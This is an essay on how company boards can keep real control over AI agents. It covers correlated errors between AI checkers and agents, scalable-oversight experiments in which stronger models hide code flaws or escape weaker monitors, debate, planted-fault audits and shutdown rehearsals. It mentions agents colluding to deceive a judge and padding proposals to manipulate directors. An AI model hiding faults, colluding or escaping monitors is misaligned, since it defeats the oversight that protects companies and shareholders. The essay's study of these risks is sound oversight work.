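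Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to measure how many patterns the writing of 38 models had in common. On ten benchmarks, the pairs with the least similar patterns had about 48% less shared failure, after allowing for chance, than the most similar pairs. Pairs whose answers merely differed in meaning showed no such drop. A board could ask for this comparison before choosing a checker, although nobody has yet shown that models picked this way catch more of each other's mistakes.

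Adding more checkers may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others outvoted it too often.

### How much do shared mistakes cost?

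Suppose the purchasing agent errs in 2% of its decisions and the checker misses 10% of errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's weaknesses, 0.2% of decisions are undetected errors.

Now suppose the two models share half of those errors, and the checker misses every shared one. These missed errors amount to 1% of decisions. The checker also misses a tenth of the other errors, which adds 0.1%. In total, 1.1% of decisions are uncaught errors, more than five times as many as before.

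| Share of the agent's errors that the checker shares | Uncaught errors in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| A quarter | 65 |
| Half | 110 |
| Nine-tenths | 182 |

Making a checker more careful would achieve little if it shared half of the agent's errors. If the agent made 200 errors, the checker would miss the 100 it shared, and cutting its miss rate on the rest from 10% to 1% would only reduce the total uncaught from 110 to 101. A checker that still missed 10% of the errors it didn't share, but shared only a quarter of the agent's errors, would reduce the total to 65.

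The example may be too pessimistic, because a model can sometimes spot a mistake in another's work that it would have made itself. Most studies of correlated errors compare models' answers without testing whether one model would catch another's mistake, but Lu and colleagues did test this. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked those of related models, and most when they checked those of models from other families. Better problem-solvers were also more likely to approve wrong answers from their own family.

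### What if the checker is weaker than the manager?

The AI checking the agent might be weaker than the agent, either because the board prefers to trust an older, simpler model or because the agent's supplier keeps its best model for the agent. Researchers call the problem of supervising a more capable AI *scalable oversight*. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four games against each other to estimate how often the weaker supervisor succeeds. They compared the models' general ability using Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

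| Game | What the weaker system has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Join other players in finding the one secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two stronger systems is arguing for the truth | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a stronger system has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a stronger system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

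Debate looks the most successful, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Success rates generally fall as the gap widens.

These estimates already allow for a chain of checkers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain narrows the gap in strength between each model and its overseer, but every check has to work. Three checks that each work 80% of the time would all work only 51% of the time.

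Backdoor Code is the game closest to the manufacturer's problem, because an agent could hide a bad term in a long contract the way an attacker hides a flaw in code. Extra ability helped the attackers more than the checkers. Stronger attackers were more likely to write flaws that worked, but they didn't hide them any better. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them.

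Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simple and that they had to tell the models to deceive. A purchasing agent that overpays by mistake isn't trying to deceive its checker, so a somewhat weaker checker could catch far more than a tenth of its errors. The low figures are more relevant if the agent is hiding something.

In a later experiment, described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker AI judge use a critic's comments to decide whether a strong model's answers to coding and logic problems were right. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tested its claims instead of repeating them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, without further rounds of argument. A board might therefore need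 only one written critique of a proposal, as long as somebody checks its claims.

These oversight methods remain largely experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

A weak checker may not be able to judge the agent's work, but Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A stronger checker is probably still the better choice for a board because it makes fewer mistakes, but the board would have to test how many of those it shares with the agent.

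### What would make a checker independent?

The checker should come from a different developer than the agent, because a developer has little reason to sell a checker that exposes faults in its own agent. This reason holds even if the two AIs still make mostly the same mistakes.

The checker also needs the same direct access to records that the board's auditors have. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) points out that a company may have a capable monitor but lack the logs and other access needed to use it.

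The board should control the checker's instructions, because a small omission can make a capable model nearly useless. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes AI monitors that did little better than chance at a check simple enough for a 20-line program. Adding one sentence that told the monitors what to compare raised their scores to almost 100%. Management could weaken a checker just as easily by deleting such a sentence.

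Directors can approve those instructions without following every check. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that people can still judge the short, stable standards used to check work, even when they can't judge each piece of work. The manufacturer's directors could read two pages of purchasing rules before a meeting and ask why they don't cover, for example, contracts that renew automatically.

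The board should pay for the checker itself, as with its auditors, and only the board should be able to dismiss it. The fee shouldn't depend on how many problems the checker reports, because its supplier would then profit from false alarms.

The checking AI and the purchasing agent should have no private way to communicate. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced agents might work together to deceive a judge. If the checker needs to question the purchasing agent, it could do so through a channel that the board's auditors can read.

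Finally, the board should test the checker with planted faults. Its auditors could take 200 old contracts, put a fault in 100 of them and leave the other 100 alone to see how often the checker reports a problem where none was planted. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), researchers planted faults in AI agents' tools. The agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault, partly because the test environments produced real errors of their own.

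The kind of fault matters as much as the number. Suppose people invent all 100 faults, and the checker finds 90. The directors would conclude that it misses 10% of errors, but in the example where it shares half of the agent's errors, it misses 55% of them. To discover this, the auditors should include real mistakes by the agent that people found in some other way, such as when a factory ran out of steel. They could also have a copy of the agent hide bad terms in some of the contracts, as the attackers did in Backdoor Code.

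### What if the directors can't follow the checker either?

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. The company could address the second problem by having its payment system hold any large contract the checker disputes until a person has looked at it. But directors who can't understand either system could end up approving whatever the checker approves, which would leave their control as nominal as before.

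Board members can still notice when the two systems disagree, even if they can't follow either one. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) calls agreement between models weak evidence that they are right, but disagreement "strong evidence that something deserves a look". If the checker that shares half of the agent's errors also objected to 5% of good decisions, then in 10,000 decisions it would object to 90 bad ones and 490 good ones. About 16% of the disputed decisions would be bad, compared with 1.2% of those that both systems accepted.

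In a quarter with 300 contracts, that would mean about 17 disputes. At half an hour each, a director could read them all in nine hours, instead of the 150 needed to read every contract. But the director would find fewer than three of the six bad ones.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) found a similar benefit with small models. It measured how unlikely the first model's answer was according to a second model. On a general-knowledge test, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for chance.

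Checking only the cases where two AI systems disagree will miss the mistakes they share. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied two simpler machine-learning systems that sorted security alerts by severity. The two agreed in 57.2% of the cases that their combined system got wrong. They agreed in 90.6% of the dangerous cases, in which the combined system underrated a threat, partly because it took the more cautious view whenever they differed. Making one of the two more accurate reduced how often they disagreed. A quarter with few disputes could therefore mean that the manufacturer's systems have improved or that they now share more mistakes, so the auditors should keep sampling contracts that both accepted.

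When both systems agree on a large decision, the board could have two AIs debate it from opposite sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. After participants read a debate between two AIs, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Participants who instead questioned a single AI arguing for one answer did not improve. Both debaters were copies of the same model, so the benefit came from making them take opposite sides.

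That is still not much better than chance. Groups did better, and a weighted vote raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which is encouraging for a board with ten members. AI judges weaker than the debaters had mixed results, and some became less accurate, so a board shouldn't assume it can hand the judging to a third AI.

Directors might find it easier to judge a dispute if the two systems first worked out where they differed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested this with AI judges. When the systems resolved their disagreement step by step instead of holding an ordinary debate, the weakest judge's results improved by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did slightly worse. At the manufacturer, a dispute over a $3 million steel contract might come down to whether the supplier's five-day delivery time includes customs clearance, which a director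 could settle by phoning the supplier.

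## How can one tell real board control from nominal control?

Shareholders can't tell from board minutes which directors did some real supervision. A director who phoned a steel supplier to check a delivery time looks the same in the minutes as a colleague who voted without opening the papers. European regulators and courts have a similar problem with bank clerks and recruiters who approve whatever a computer recommends. Few of their standards were written for boards, but most can be adapted.

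### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
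- ignore, override or reverse that output
- halt it with a "stop" button or something similar
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The last item requires only awareness of automation bias, and a director could have that and still approve 40 proposals without reading them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes an uneven division of responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Yet deployers decide how much time their reviewers get.

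The EU postponed Article 14, along with other duties, in July 2026. It will apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and to AI covered by EU product safety laws from 2 August 2028.

The article is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it could help a job applicant whom the manufacturer's agents reject, but not a shareholder whose money they waste on overpriced steel. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button, but finding out whether anyone would press it in time requires an experiment.

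### When is a human decision really automated?

EU data protection law addresses more directly whether a human made any difference. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affects them. A decision might seem to fall outside this rule if a human only clicked to approve it.

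The EU's highest court rejected a similar argument in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA said it only provided information and its clients made the decisions. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw "strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Under a narrower reading, companies could have avoided the rule on automated decisions by having one firm calculate the score and another sign the refusal.

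By the same reasoning, an agent effectively decides a matter if the directors would have approved whatever it recommended. But a high approval rate doesn't prove this, because the agent may have anticipated the board's wishes. A bank, by contrast, has little say in how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines saying that companies can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making from Britain's data protection regulator (ICO), says that real involvement requires a reviewer with the training to understand the system, the authority to change the outcome and a chance to do so before the decision takes effect. The reviewer must also consider the relevant facts in every case. Neither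 making spot checks nor having designed the system counts as real involvement.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows how easily organisations misjudge whether human control is real. Most employers the ICO examined thought their recruitment software only supported human decisions. In one example, a manager reads the answers of candidates marked green, but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as fully automated. Likewise, a board that spent two hours examining a merger and then approved eleven other proposals in ten minutes would have real control over the merger but probably only nominal control over the rest.

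According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, Dutch guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. A director who only rereads the agent's figures would fail that standard.

Reviewers also need real power. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of an algorithm that standardised British exam grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Even people who do have that power may hesitate to use it, because they will look foolish if the system turns out to be right.

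No board could meet the ICO's standard for all 300 supplier contracts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) agrees with Kolt that checking everything defeats the purpose of having an agent, but adds that watching only overall patterns reveals some harm too late. It proposes that people set the agent's rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, inspect what it did and then revise the rules.

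The ICO wouldn't count rule-setting as human involvement, because setting a rule can't change the outcome for a particular person. That standard makes sense for a job applicant, who needs somebody to look at her case. A board mainly needs its agents to follow its policy across thousands of decisions, so it could apply the ICO's standard to reserved matters and Baum and colleagues' approach to everything else.

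### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two necessary conditions for control. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant the conditions to apply more widely.

The first condition is **tracking**. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. It must also respond to the relevant facts. For example, one piece of software seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but was really checking for snow in the background, so it failed when somebody showed it a husky in the snow.

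An agent can also do what its board wants for the wrong reason. Suppose the manufacturer's directors forbid buying all the company's steel from one country. The agent buys from two countries, but only because that is cheapest. An auditor could change the offers so that one country is cheapest for all the steel, then replay the decision 20 times with the ban and 20 times without. If the agent buys everything from that country in all 40 runs, the directors' policy has no effect.

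Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under human control if it responds to the reasons of its designers instead of its users. Shareholders should apply a stricter test, because an AI agent that follows its supplier's wishes is not under the board's control.

The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. Their responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for deciding to drink before driving. Directors who can't stop an agent in August may be responsible for appointing it in June without arranging a way to stop it. An engineer at the supplier could satisfy this condition even if no director does, so a board should have at least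 one director who understands the agent well enough to satisfy it too.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people can take the blame when an automated system they barely controlled goes wrong, protecting the system much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers mostly blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

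Directors could end up in this position if a company keeps them mainly to have someone to blame. But they have more choice than a plant operator on a night shift, because they appoint the agent, set its powers and can resign. It is fairer to blame directors who never arranged a way to stop their agent than directors who checked carefully but were given false records. A junior employee with the title "agent supervisor" and no power to stop anything is more likely than a director to become a crumple zone.

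A director's legal responsibility is therefore poor evidence of control. An examiner has to look at what the board does.

### Why refusal rates mislead

Suppose 2% of an agent's proposals are bad and the board refuses 0.1% of all proposals. Out of 1,000 proposals, 20 are bad and the board refuses one. Even if that one is bad, the board has refused only 5% of the bad proposals.

This calculation requires knowing that 2% of proposals are bad, which can't be worked out from the refusal rate. If only one proposal in 1,000 were bad, the same board might have caught every bad one. Independent auditors could estimate the share of bad proposals by examining a random sample of all proposals, including refused ones. But if they found four bad proposals in a sample of 200, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The board could be catching at most 20% of bad proposals if the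 true share were 0.5%, and at most 2% if it were 5%.

A higher refusal rate isn't necessarily better. The table shows four invented boards that each receive 1,000 proposals, 20 of them bad.

| What the board does | Refused | Sent back for changes | Bad proposals caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves almost everything | 1 | 0 | At most 1 (5%) |
| Refuses at random | 20 | 0 | 0.4 on average (2%) |
| Refuses after careful checks | 20 | 0 | 15 (75%) |
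| Has bad proposals changed | 0 | 30 | 16 (80%) |

The board that never refuses anything catches the most.

Real boards also vote on too few proposals for their refusal rate to mean much. If a board receives 40 proposals a year and each has a 2% chance of being bad, there is a 45% chance that none will be, and even a perfect board would then have nothing to refuse. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists override frequency as a possible measure of oversight, but warns that a system needing frequent intervention is probably badly designed. A high refusal rate could therefore be due to a bad agent as well as a watchful board.

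### Five better tests

Shareholders rarely see board papers, so to judge the board's control they would need the company to admit an outside examiner, or a regulator to require one. The examiner could run five tests, several of which resemble items on the EDPS checklist. The checklist is meant for EU institutions to assess themselves, but much of it would suit a board.

**Time spent on each reserved matter** is the easiest to measure. If the paper on a $3 million contract takes two hours to read and the typical director had it open for nine minutes, most of them didn't read it properly. An average across all matters would hide this, because one long merger discussion can offset eleven hasty votes. Directors could cheat by leaving the paper open without reading it, so the examiner could ask them a few unannounced questions about it, such as what happens if the supplier delivers late.

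**Changes to proposals** are better evidence, because they show that the board affected what happened. The examiner would compare the agent's first draft with what the company finally did, and count only changes that a director initiated and that affected important terms. But an agent could ask for $4 million when it needs $3 million, so that the directors cut the extra million and believe they had influence. Its earlier drafts and calculations might reveal the padding. If there are few changes, the examiner should run the tracking test before concluding that the board has no influence, because the agent may already be following the board's wishes.

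**Information from outside management** shows whether the directors could have discovered something the agent left out. For each reserved matter, the examiner would list the important facts that reached the board through channels management doesn't control. A board could pad the list by hiring a consultant who gets all the figures from the agent, so the examiner should trace each fact to its origin. Directors could also call outside sources after they had decided, so it would be a bad sign if no outside answer had ever delayed or changed a vote.

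**Planted faulty proposals** show directly how many bad proposals the board catches, as planted faults do for an AI checker. The examiner might mix ten of these into the 80 real proposals the board receives over two years. One might contain a sales forecast that contradicts the factory's budget. If the board asks for the information that would expose the fault, that should count as catching it.

Ten is a small sample, so a board that catches only half of such faults would still have about a 5% chance of catching eight or more. One trusted person should know about each planted proposal and be able to cancel it after the vote. A fake merger could leak and move the share price, so mergers are better left to a separate exercise.

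Because management could warn the directors or choose faults that are easy to spot, the examiner should choose the faults and, as with an AI checker, include some real past mistakes. Directors who knew about the test could also send everything back, so the examiner should count false alarms here too.

A rehearsed shutdown tests whether the board could act on what it finds. The examiner picks the day, a director tells the AI agents to stop, and the examiner measures how long they take to stop and how many of its normal customer orders the company can still fill. Management could game this test by defining "agents" so narrowly that many of them keep working. To catch this, the examiner should watch the company's bank and email accounts for activity that no human started.

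A successful rehearsal shows that the directors can stop the agents, but they may still be unwilling to do so in a real case. The examiner could ask them to write down in advance what would make them pause an agent. If they wrote "a failed audit", and an agent later failed one and kept working without any explanation in the minutes, the examiner should give the rehearsal little weight.
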